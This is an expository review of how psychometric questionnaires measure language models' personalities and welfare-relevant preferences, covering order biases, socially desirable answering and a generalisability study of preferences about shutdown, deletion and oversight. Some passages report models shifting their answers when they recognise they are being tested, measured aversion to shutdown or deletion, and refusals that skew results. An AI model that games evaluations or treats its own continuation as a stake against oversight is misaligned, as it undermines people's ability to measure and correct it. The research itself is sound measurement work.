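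The rise in "no" answers to the plain yes/no questions remains, but it may come from the neutral version, which always listed the same option first. A preference for the first option would raise that option's baseline rate, so every other version would appear to shift answers away from it. The study is good evidence that wording changes models' answers, but it doesn't establish a general bias toward "no". Its questions are also about legal documents, so the results may be a poor guide to how models describe themselves.

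### Position, number and letter

Reversing the answer options tests for response biases other than a tendency to agree. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) found that when the options carried index labels, reversing them changed the personality results of every model tested. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) also found statistically significant changes in scores.

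Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times in each format. When the answer options were reversed, every model chose the normally first option more often in its new position at the end, with increases ranging from 5% to about 2,000%. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave identical distributions of answers in both orders on 69% of the questions, while the smallest Llama model never did. The paper is inconsistent about whether the option numbers moved with their labels, so the models may have preferred either the last position or a particular number.

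Other experiments suggest that an option's letter often matters more than its position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that removing the letters from multiple-choice options made models' choices much more even, while moving the letters to different positions changed little. One Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% on questions whose correct answers were evenly distributed. *GYROval* also reports that telling models the options are in random order, or asking them to reason first, doesn't remove the bias.

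Order effects seem to be smaller in newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found an average preference for the first-listed option of only 2.1 percentage points in its screening questions, and the answer was the same all 33 times in 83% of model-question combinations. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which leaned toward the last-listed option by 23 points on yes/no questions but toward the first-listed one by 16 points when it restated its view freely. The same model can have opposite order biases in different formats, so one small check at the start of a study may not be enough.

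*GYROval* shows how an order bias could be mistaken for stable values. The benchmark presents 224 situations, each with two acceptable courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that express one of two opposing values. The ranking of twenty models stayed fairly stable across topics and the roles the models played, and eleven of them also kept their approximate ranks across languages and temperatures. But Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the option expressing the scored value came second in 129 of the 141 items they could classify. A model that favours the second option would therefore score high under all these conditions. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its details are missing from the records, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with both orders.

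### Reversing the labels on half the items

Writing good reverse-keyed items is laborious, so Meyer and colleagues suggest leaving the items unchanged and reversing the answer scale for half of them. On some items 1 would mean "very inaccurate" and 5 "very accurate", and on the others the labels would be swapped. They had not tested the idea, and it appears to remain untested as of December 2026.

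The studies' own checks show that reversing the scale for every item doesn't remove response bias. A model that tends to choose high numbers then leans toward disagreement on every item instead of agreement, so the bias still makes the items correlate. When half the scales are reversed, the same tendency raises some scores and lowers others, so it cancels out in the total.

Reversing the answer options only works for a preference for a number or a position. A model that prefers the words "very accurate" will choose them wherever they appear. Suppose Models C and D both have a trait score of 3 on a scale of forward items. Model C's answers lean one point toward higher numbers, and Model D's lean one point toward agreement.

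| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Items with ordinary labels | 4 | 4 |
| Items with reversed labels, converted back | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |

Half-reversed labels give the correct score for Model C but do not change Model D's bias. They also can't help with a model that rejects statements about feelings in both directions. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether biases like Model C's or Model D's are more common. A researcher can find out by giving models the same items with ordinary and with fully reversed labels, converting the answers back to agreement, and calculating each model's b both times. If b changes sign, the bias is toward a number or position, and if b stays the same, it is toward agreement or disagreement.

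The closest existing procedure asks each question half the time with the answer labels reversed, instead of reversing the labels for half of the questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used it with a small Phi-3 model that simulated survey participants. The average answers in the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined the answers from both orders. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also used both orders for every item. The procedure requires asking each item at least twice, but it removes the preference for a number or position from each item's score as well as from the total, so researchers can still compare individual items.

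Combining both kinds of reversal separates all three influences. Let a be a push toward agreement and p a push toward higher numbers, and convert every answer so that a high value means agreement. The four average answers are then:

| | Ordinary labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forward items | θ + a + p | θ + a − p |
| Reverse items | 2m − θ + a + p | 2m − θ + a − p |

Half the difference between the columns is p, half the difference between the rows is θ − m, and the average of all four cells is m + a. When a model chooses between two substantive options, as in *GYROval*, there is no statement to agree with, so asking every question in both orders is enough to remove a constant preference for one position.

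## Studies of socially desirable answering

Reversing both the items and the labels does not remove socially desirable responding from the trait score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards, who in 1953 described it as the relationship between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely respondents are to claim it.

Balanced keying can't distinguish a respondent that overstates its calmness from one that really is calm, because both agree with "I keep my cool" and reject "I worry". Suppose three models have a true neuroticism of 3 on a five-point scale, but shift their answers toward calm by 0, 0.5 and 1 point. They average 3, 2.5 and 2 on the worry items, and 3, 3.5 and 4 on the calm ones. Across the models, the two sets of averages correlate at −1, as they would if the models really differed in neuroticism.

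Psychologists have tried to measure socially desirable answering separately, for example with the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960. The scale consists of clearly flattering or unflattering statements, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", and a person who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. To adapt it for language models, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* dropped 17 statements about emotions, thoughts and real-world interactions, leaving 16. The remaining statements are still hard to interpret, because an assistant that apologises whenever a user corrects it may be describing itself accurately when it claims to admit its mistakes. Other studies therefore keep the items the same and change the situation to see whether the answers become more flattering.

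### Seeing more of the questionnaire

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh context for each batch. The table shows GPT-4's scores with one item per prompt and with twenty. For comparison, it also gives GPT-5's scores and human averages, both on a different Big Five questionnaire, from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*.

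| Trait | GPT-4, 1 item | GPT-4, 20 items | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end of every trait, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. The other models' scores also shifted when the batch grew from one item to ten, from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3. All these models are now obsolete, but GPT-5's profile is still mostly flattering, though its extraversion is ordinary.

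Salecha and colleagues also tested whether a growing tendency to agree could explain the shift. GPT-4's answers shifted by 0.76 points (1.15 standard deviations) when all items were worded positively and by 0.37 points (0.54) when all were reversed. A tendency to agree adds to the first shift and subtracts from the second, so their average, 0.57 points, estimates the part that comes from desirability. That is about three quarters of the shift on the positive version. The estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, and misreading them would also shrink the shift. But it supports Salecha and colleagues' view that a tendency to agree does not fully explain the shift.

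The researchers suggest that models give socially desirable answers because they detect that they are being tested. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as when it saw five items together. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

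The experiment with the explicit label is the best evidence for this explanation, because it shows that the shift doesn't require a long prompt. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 was trying to impress anyone. When items were presented one at a time, its scores were all within 0.64 points of the midpoint, and its extraversion score was exactly 3.00. A model might treat an isolated item as inapplicable and choose the middle option until the prompt makes clear that it should answer as someone with a personality. A model that gives every isolated item the same number would also score near the midpoint on a balanced scale. In either case, the single-item scores would not be a baseline of honest answers.

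In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, giving them the items either singly or together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the models reported significantly better health or healthier habits when they saw all the items. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley discusses midpoint answering as one possible cause of this shift. Another is that a full questionnaire may prompt a more clinical style of answer.

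The average depression score in the general population is about 3, so the answers to isolated items were less realistic. In all 14 combinations, presenting the full questionnaire brought the model's score closer to the population average that O'Malley lists. O'Malley doesn't formally compare the scores with these averages, because they come from particular samples and his prompt didn't specify an age or sex. Still, presenting the full questionnaire may simply have helped the models portray an ordinary person, who isn't severely depressed.

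This can't explain GPT-4's personality scores, which moved away from the human average on every trait except openness. Desirability is a better explanation, though the scores might also have shifted because GPT-4 recognised the task and defaulted to its usual assistant character.

Other evidence on recognition is mixed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports that models answered items about the same trait less consistently when the items were rewritten to make the trait less obvious. This fits the idea that models respond to the trait they recognise, but the rewritten items may also measure it less well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues (2026), who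 found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A model's ability to name a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that recognition changed its answers.

Recognition of being tested may also depend on the persona. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that commented most on being tested was one the prompt described as wary of exploitation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experimenters ran each item once per character, in one continuous conversation.

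### Instructions to make a good impression

Researchers can ask a model outright for flattering answers, so that they don't have to guess whether it has noticed a test. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave respondents the same inventory under two instructions, once to be as honest as possible and present themselves as they really are, and once to give "a really good impression". Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families each played 50 synthetic personas, with Big Five traits drawn at random and described in the prompt. The models rated 60 statements from 1 to 7.

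Okada and colleagues estimated trait scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that allow some statements to reflect a trait more strongly than others. They then subtracted each persona's honest score from its good-impression score and calculated

d_z = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts across personas

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive value always means a move toward the desirable end. All nine models moved that way on all five traits, with effects comparable to those seen in people told to fake their answers.

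d_z mainly shows how uniformly a model followed the instruction, so it can be large even when scores moved little. If personas shift by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, d_z is 2. If they shift by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, d_z is only 1.

It also measures the ability to fake, which may be a poor guide to how much models fake without being told to. Martínez and Salgado (2021) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* that people fake more in experiments than when they apply for real jobs.

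### Choosing between equally flattering statements

A forced-choice questionnaire makes respondents compare statements instead of rating each one. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) describes formats in which respondents pick the statement that fits them best, rank several statements, or choose the most and least accurate ones. If the statements are equally flattering, wanting to look good gives respondents no reason to choose one over another.

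Okada and colleagues arranged their 60 statements into 30 pairs matched for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a separate set of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. For example, it paired "Remain calm under pressure" with "Respect others" (both 9.00), and "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63). Respondents indicate on a seven-point scale which statement describes them better, and by how much.

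The simplest way to score forced choices is to give a trait one point each time the respondent chooses its statement. Suppose two respondents compare calmness, kindness and orderliness, one pair at a time, and always choose the trait they have more of.

| | Calmness | Kindness | Orderliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent P, true level | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Respondent Q, true level | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
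| Score of either respondent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

P is much calmer than Q, but they get the same score. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show which of a respondent's traits are strongest but can't be used to compare respondents. Because the total is fixed, one trait's score can rise only if another's falls, which creates negative correlations between traits.

Okada and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the answer to a pair depends on

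η = (a_R·θ_R − a_L·θ_L) / √2

where θ_R and θ_L are the respondent's levels on the traits behind the right and left statements. The weight a is how strongly a statement reflects its trait, with a minus sign for reverse-keyed statements. If both weights are 1, the answer depends only on the difference between the two traits. If one weight is 1 and the other is −1, it depends on their sum, so the answer carries information about the respondent's overall level.

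In the published inventory, 12 of the 30 pairs combine a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement. All 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait whose high end is undesirable. If neuroticism is scored as emotional stability, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. This is hard to avoid when statements are matched on desirability, because matching tends to pair two desirable statements or two undesirable ones. If a respondent moves equally far toward the desirable end of all five traits, the answers change only to the extent that the paired statements have unequal weights. The inventory is therefore poor at detecting such a shift, whether the respondent is faking or really has more desirable traits.

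Okada and colleagues treat a d_z of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as unacceptable. Most models were above 0.5 with ordinary ratings. The forced-choice format lowered d_z for every model, usually to below 0.5, although some models still showed a noticeable effect. The format makes it harder to fake a good profile, but partly by discarding information about how good the profile is overall.

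The same loss probably helps explain why forced choice recovered the personas' traits less accurately. Okada and colleagues correlated the personas' assigned traits with their scores under the honest instruction. The correlation was generally lower with forced choice than with ratings, but mostly stayed at .50 or above. That is a lenient standard, since at .50 the scores share only a quarter of their variance with the assigned traits. One reason for the drop, which Okada and colleagues acknowledge, is that the forced-choice version collected 30 answers and the rating version 60. Another is that desirable traits tended to go together in the personas, as they do in people. Based on the correlations used to generate the personas, about 45% of the variance in a typical trait comes from a persona's average level across all five traits. A test that measured the differences between traits perfectly,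 but not this average, would reach a correlation of only about .74.

Forced choice doesn't always prevent faking in humans either. For conscientiousness, Martínez and Salgado found a faking effect of 1.27 standard deviations with fully ipsative formats and 0.49 with partly ipsative ones. Didenko and colleagues cite McClendon's warning that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. A preference for the left or right statement is a likely example, which is why Okada and colleagues randomised the sides.

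The personas make it possible to check accuracy, but the results don't show how models describe themselves. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge how similar statements were to their "nature as an AI". The models rated 120 statements individually and ranked them in blocks of three. Each block covered three different traits, and its statements were within two points of each other on a ten-point desirability scale, a much looser match than in Okada and colleagues' inventory. The first-ranked statement scored +1, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements.

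In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Extraversion was much lower with forced choice. Li and colleagues consider the lower score closer to the models' real characteristics, since models have no social life. But the forced-choice scoring is close to the simple kind, so the low score may only mean that the models ranked other traits higher. For the same reason, the scores only weakly support the conclusion that forced choice better captures differences between models.

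Li and colleagues also report higher consistency with forced choice (.78 to .93) than with ratings (.33 to .85), but these figures aren't comparable. The index for ratings falls when forward and reverse items give different trait scores, so it reflects directional response bias. The forced-choice index measures whether a model ranks the same statements the same way when their order in the prompt changes. It can't fall below .50, and random rankings would average about .66. Neither index measures socially desirable responding, and the study had no good-impression condition to measure it.

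### What an honest answer could be

In Okada and colleagues' experiment, an answer counts as honest if it fits the persona in the prompt. A model answering as itself has no assigned profile to match, and its training has already favoured desirable answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that post-training tends to make self-reports less variable and to shift them toward higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Johannes Eichstaedt, interviewed about the batch experiment in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), suspects that training on human feedback encourages the flattering answers. He adds that nobody taught the models how to answer a personality survey.

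A model would get the same questionnaire score whether this training made it calmer in its conversations or only changed how it describes itself. The answer "I keep my cool" is flattering in both cases but accurate only in the first.

Comparing a model's answers under honest and good-impression instructions may miss socially desirable answering. The comparison assumes that a respondent has a candid answer and a more flattering one, as a job applicant might. Post-training may leave a model with only the flattering answer, which it gives under both instructions. The standardized difference between the two sets of answers (d_z) would then be close to zero, so the models that training had changed most could appear to be the least biased.

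The word "honest" may itself prompt a model to answer as its trained character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models scored lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy when the prompt described them as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The experiment can't separate the effect of "honest" from the effects of the other two adjectives, but the result is a reason not to assume that answers given under an honesty instruction are free of desirability bias.

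For a trait like conscientiousness, researchers can count an answer as honest if it matches the model's behaviour, such as whether it finishes tasks and admits mistakes. But calm behaviour wouldn't show that a model is being honest when it denies anxiety or distress, because training may have taught it both the denial and the behaviour.

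## Studies that put the same question through different instruments

When nobody can check a model's answer against a record, a researcher can still ask for the same information in another way. A model that minds being shut down should give shutdown a low rating, choose other outcomes over it and give something up to avoid it. If these methods disagree, at least one score depends on how the researcher asked, though the answer could be false even if they all agree.

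Early studies showed that the way questions are presented affects a model's answers. In 2023, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* put the same personality questions into three prompts with equivalent meanings and got significantly different scores from the same model. *LLMs and Personalities*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, gave the Big Five Inventory and the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire to models of various sizes with various personas. Shuffling the questions changed the answers substantially. Including the conversation history also changed them substantially and, unexpectedly, made them more variable. Larger models gave more consistent answers under most personas. Tosato and colleagues later found similar results with far more data.

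None of this shows how much of an apparent difference between models comes from the instrument. Measuring that requires every model to answer every question through every instrument.

### Splitting a score into its sources

The intraclass correlation divides variance into a part between respondents and a part within them. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides it into as many parts as the design allows. Suppose several models evaluate several outcomes, such as shutdown or free time, through several instruments, with repeated runs. A score can then be unusually low or high for any of these reasons:

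| Source of variance | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One model gives high scores to everything |
| Instrument | One format produces high scores for everything |
| Outcome | All models accept free time more readily than shutdown |
| Model × instrument | One model gives high scores, but only in one format |
| Instrument × outcome | One format makes shutdown look worse for every model |
| Model × outcome | One model minds shutdown more than the others do, in every format |
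| Model × instrument × outcome | One model minds shutdown more than the others do, but only in one format |
| Run | The same prompt gets a different answer the second time |

The model × outcome component, var(MO), measures how preferences differ between models. A researcher who uses only one instrument can't separate it from the model × instrument × outcome component, var(MIO), which captures differences that disappear or change with another instrument.

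The estimates come from subtracting mean squares, as for the intraclass correlation. With i instruments and r runs, the expected mean square is i·r·var(MO) + r·var(MIO) + var(E) for model × outcome and r·var(MIO) + var(E) for the three-way interaction. The difference between the two mean squares, divided by i·r, estimates var(MO). When var(MO) is small, chance can make this estimate negative, and researchers then usually set it to zero.

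The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that would persist if someone drew the instruments and runs afresh:

G = var(MO) / (var(MO) + var(MIO)/i + var(E)/(i·r))

More instruments shrink both error terms. More runs shrink only the last one.

### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied this method to preferences that matter for model welfare, on which published findings conflict. Hung cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that models have coherent preferences and that larger models have more coherent ones, and Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), who found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

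Hung therefore kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the instrument. The fifteen outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight, repetitive work and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 3 (the same Llama model with different post-training), GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model completed five runs of every format in August 2026, at temperature 1 with reasoning on.

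| Format | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described outcomes | Utility from a Thurstonian model |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Utility from a Thurstonian model |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points while a cost, given as a number, rises | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
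| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

Because these scores have different units, Hung standardised them within each combination of model and instrument. This sets three parts of the variance to zero by construction: model, instrument and model × instrument. Three models also had missing scores, which the method of estimation doesn't allow, so the analysis covers only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. These are the remaining parts:

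| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Run | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Differences between runs account for nearly a third of the variance. In *Stable Personas*, differences between conversations accounted for only about 7%, but its prompts assigned personas of low, moderate and high intensity, which widened the spread of scores.

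Hung's main result is the ratio 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or .876. Of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% changes with the instrument. For the full design of five instruments and five runs, the generalisability coefficient is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = .348

With one instrument and one run it is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = .051

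A coefficient of .80 is a common requirement for decisions about individual cases. Solving the formula for the number of instruments, with five runs each, gives

i = (.80/.20) × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

so a study would need 38. The next table gives Hung's projections for other designs. The last column, calculated from the same components, shows what happens when the number of runs has no limit.

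| Instruments | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .051 | .096 | .109 | .124 |
| 5 | .210 | .348 | .378 | .415 |
| 10 | .347 | .516 | .549 | .587 |
| 40 | .680 | .810 | .830 | .850 |

Doubling the runs from five to ten raises the coefficient from .348 to .378, while doubling the instruments raises it to .516. With only one instrument, the coefficient cannot exceed .124, however often a study repeats the questions, because repetition does not reduce the three-way part.

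The estimate of 38 instruments is very uncertain, though. Applying Shrout and Fleiss's confidence interval method to these components gives a range of about .04 to .58 around the .348, so reaching .80 could take anywhere from 15 to more than 500 instruments. The conclusion that adding instruments helps more than adding runs is much safer than this estimate.

### Whether noise could produce the result

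Instruments that measure the same preferences with different precision will give somewhat different results, so the share that depends on the instrument would be above zero even if the format made no difference. In this study, a forced-choice score uses 30 comparisons and a numerical ramp score uses five levels. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences and all five formats measured it. The share averaged .278 and never exceeded .442, so imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the observed .876.

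Hung had decided in advance to count only the part above this floor as evidence of an instrument effect. By that rule, 87.6% overstates the effect. The floor also depends on how much the simulated models differ from each other, because the same imprecision takes up a larger share when the models are alike. If the simulated models differed more than the real ones, the floor would be too low.

The result doesn't depend on any single instrument or model. Leaving out one instrument at a time gave shares from .813 to .934, and leaving out one model at a time gave shares from .784 to .925. Removing four outcomes that the verbal ramp couldn't grade by intensity gave a share of .777.

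### Distinctive preferences and shared ones

Hung describes .348 as the coefficient for a model's ranking of the fifteen outcomes, but it covers only the part of that ranking that differs from other models' rankings. If every model prefers free time to shutdown in every format, that preference is part of the outcome component, which the formula leaves out.

For someone who wants to know what one model prefers, and doesn't care whether other models prefer the same things, the shared part belongs in the numerator. The instrument × outcome part then belongs with the error, because a format that makes shutdown look worse for every model also distorts the ranking for this one. The coefficient becomes

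(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = .65

The coefficient is .21 with one instrument and one run, and reaching .80 takes about 11 instruments instead of 38. These figures are still poor for studies with a single instrument, but much better than the ones Hung emphasises.

Restricted range also explains the gap between the two coefficients. Averaged over formats, the five models' preferences correlate with each other at .62 to .95, so there is little difference between models to detect.

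Standardised scores, like ipsative ones, also can't show that one model minds shutdown more than another in absolute terms. Standardising gives every model's answers in a format the same spread, even if the model hardly distinguished between the outcomes. For instance, Gemini answered exactly zero on 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so its profile in that format depends on very few answers but counts as much as any other. The result holds without the exchange-rate format and without Gemini, so this can't be the main explanation for it.

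### Agreement within families of format

Hung also averaged the scores over all eight models and correlated the formats across the fifteen outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at .99, and the two ramps at .86. Forced choice correlated at .01 with the numerical ramp and at −.29 with the verbal one.

Formats that agree at .99 are nearly the same instrument, so the study has roughly three independent instruments instead of five. A welfare researcher who adds a self-prediction task to a forced-choice task will probably see the two agree and may take this as confirmation, though it is closer to asking the same thing twice. The projection of 38 instruments assumes that new ones would differ from each other as much as these five do on average, which 38 variants of forced choice would not.

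Hung oriented all the scores so that a higher value means more willingness to accept an outcome, and predicted that all ten correlations would be positive. Two were negative, both involving the verbal ramp. The original verbal ramp covered only unfavourable outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for favourable ones. Hung acknowledges that an error in the direction of that wording could have produced the negative values.

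The verbal ramp probably wasn't reversed as a whole. Correcting such an error would change its correlation with forced choice from −.29 to +.29, but it would also change its correlation with the numerical ramp from +.86 to −.86, which is hard to believe of two formats that differ mainly in using numbers or words. An error could still affect only some of the outcomes. The lack of agreement between families holds either way, because the correlation of .01 doesn't involve the verbal ramp.

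A low correlation between formats can also have a legitimate cause. Choices, prices and thresholds measure related but not necessarily identical things. A person might choose a shorter commute over a larger kitchen but be willing to pay more for the kitchen, and economists have long known that people's choices and prices sometimes rank options in opposite orders. Such disagreement would still matter for a welfare claim, because "the model prefers X to Y" isn't limited to one method of measurement.

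### Which outcomes survive a change of instrument

Hung repeated the analysis for each outcome separately. In these analyses, the model component measures the differences, common to all formats, in how the five models evaluate that outcome relative to the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Model | Model × instrument | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | .894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | .769 |
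| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | .746 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | .624 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | .305 |
| Memory across conversations | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Compute reduction | 0 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Leaving a distressing conversation | 0 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Weight deletion | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |

Human oversight is the only outcome above .80. Even with just five models, its confidence interval, calculated as before, runs from about .60 to .99. The interval for criticism, the second-best result, runs from about .15 to .97, so that result could easily be due to chance.

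The coefficient for weight deletion is zero, but its model × instrument component is the largest of the fifteen outcomes. The models placed deletion very differently, and those differences changed from one format to the next. The zero therefore doesn't show that the models have no aversion to deletion or that they all answered alike. Two research groups using different formats could each publish a clear, repeatable ranking of models by aversion to deletion, and the two rankings might be unrelated.

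These zeros matter because developers already act on these issues. Hung notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, and that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can end a distressing conversation. Neither policy has to depend on a measured difference between models. A developer can let models end conversations as a precaution, with little downside, without knowing which model has the strongest preference for it.

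The study also lacks some of the instruments most relevant to self-report. Hung planned a behavioural task but didn't build it, and couldn't get a licence for a well-being questionnaire in time. A retirement interview produced transcripts but no scores. All the API calls were made within 102 minutes, so the runs measure random variation but not change over time.

### Refusals and missing answers

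Of the 3,000 scores in Hung's full design, 158 (5.3%) were missing. Hermes accounted for 114 of them, Claude for 39 and Llama for about five. The method needs a complete set of scores, so even a few missing ones were enough to exclude a model. The analysis kept 62.5% of the data, and the excluded models included Claude, the only one in the group whose developer publishes welfare assessments.

Hermes and Claude had missing scores for different reasons. Hermes often wrote until it hit the length limit, and more than half of its responses were in the wrong format. Claude gave a usable answer to 63.3% of the questions and refused 18.4%. On the exchange-rate format, every answer from Claude that Hung could score was exactly zero, so there were no differences between outcomes to analyse. Across the whole group, the exchange-rate questions got usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3%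 for the verbal ramp.

Hung concludes that the answers are not missing at random. Gaps that depend on what the answer would have been bias the estimates, whereas random gaps would only make them less precise. Suppose a model would object to deletion in 60 out of 100 fresh contexts and accept it in 40, but post-training makes it refuse to answer in half of the conversations where it would have objected. The researcher sees 30 objections and 40 acceptances, and reports that the model objects 43% of the time instead of 60%. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

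Gaps are concentrated in a few models and formats, but this shows only that they aren't spread evenly. No one can observe what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused. But developers often train models specifically to avoid claims about their feelings, so Claude's refusals are probably related to the answers it would have given. This is much less likely for Hermes, whose problem was mostly technical and might be solved by a higher length limit.

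The missing answers also undermine a comparison that could have shown where preferences come from. Hermes and Llama share a base model and differ only in post-training. Their preferences correlated at .05, while Llama's correlated at .57 to .60 with those of GPT, GLM and DeepSeek. But Hermes's scores are so noisy that they correlate weakly with every other model's, so its low correlation with Llama isn't good evidence that post-training shapes the answers.

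A researcher can report refusals as a result in their own right, by model and by format, instead of only dropping them.

### A well-being scale with irrelevant additions

Hung couldn't license the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure six aspects of well-being, including autonomy, purpose in life and self-acceptance. In an earlier welfare experiment, three Claude models and a Hermes model answered an adapted version of it. They answered each of the 42 items in a fresh context, with 20 runs per condition at a temperature of 0.7. The experimenters then kept the items the same but added an irrelevant instruction to the prompt, telling the model to answer inside a code block, end sentences with mathematical symbols, put a flower emoji after every word, rate an unrelated dialogue first, or assume that it disliked cats.

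Totals can range from 42 to 294, with higher scores meaning greater well-being.

| Addition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| Mathematical symbols | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Flower emoji | 199 | 175 | – | 183 |
| Unrelated dialogue | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

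With nothing added to the prompt, Opus 4's total was 178, with a standard deviation of only 4.8 between runs. Asking for a code block raised the total to 204, a 26-point increase that was more than five times the standard deviation. The score was equally stable with the code block, so repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed the difference.

Sonnet 3.7 has no score for the flower condition because it refused too many items, usually saying that an AI shouldn't respond to such a statement. It had answered the same statements in every other condition. Refusals can therefore depend on irrelevant features of the prompt as much as scores do. The experimenters also chose these four models partly because most of the others they tried refused frequently, so the sample leaves out the models that refused most.

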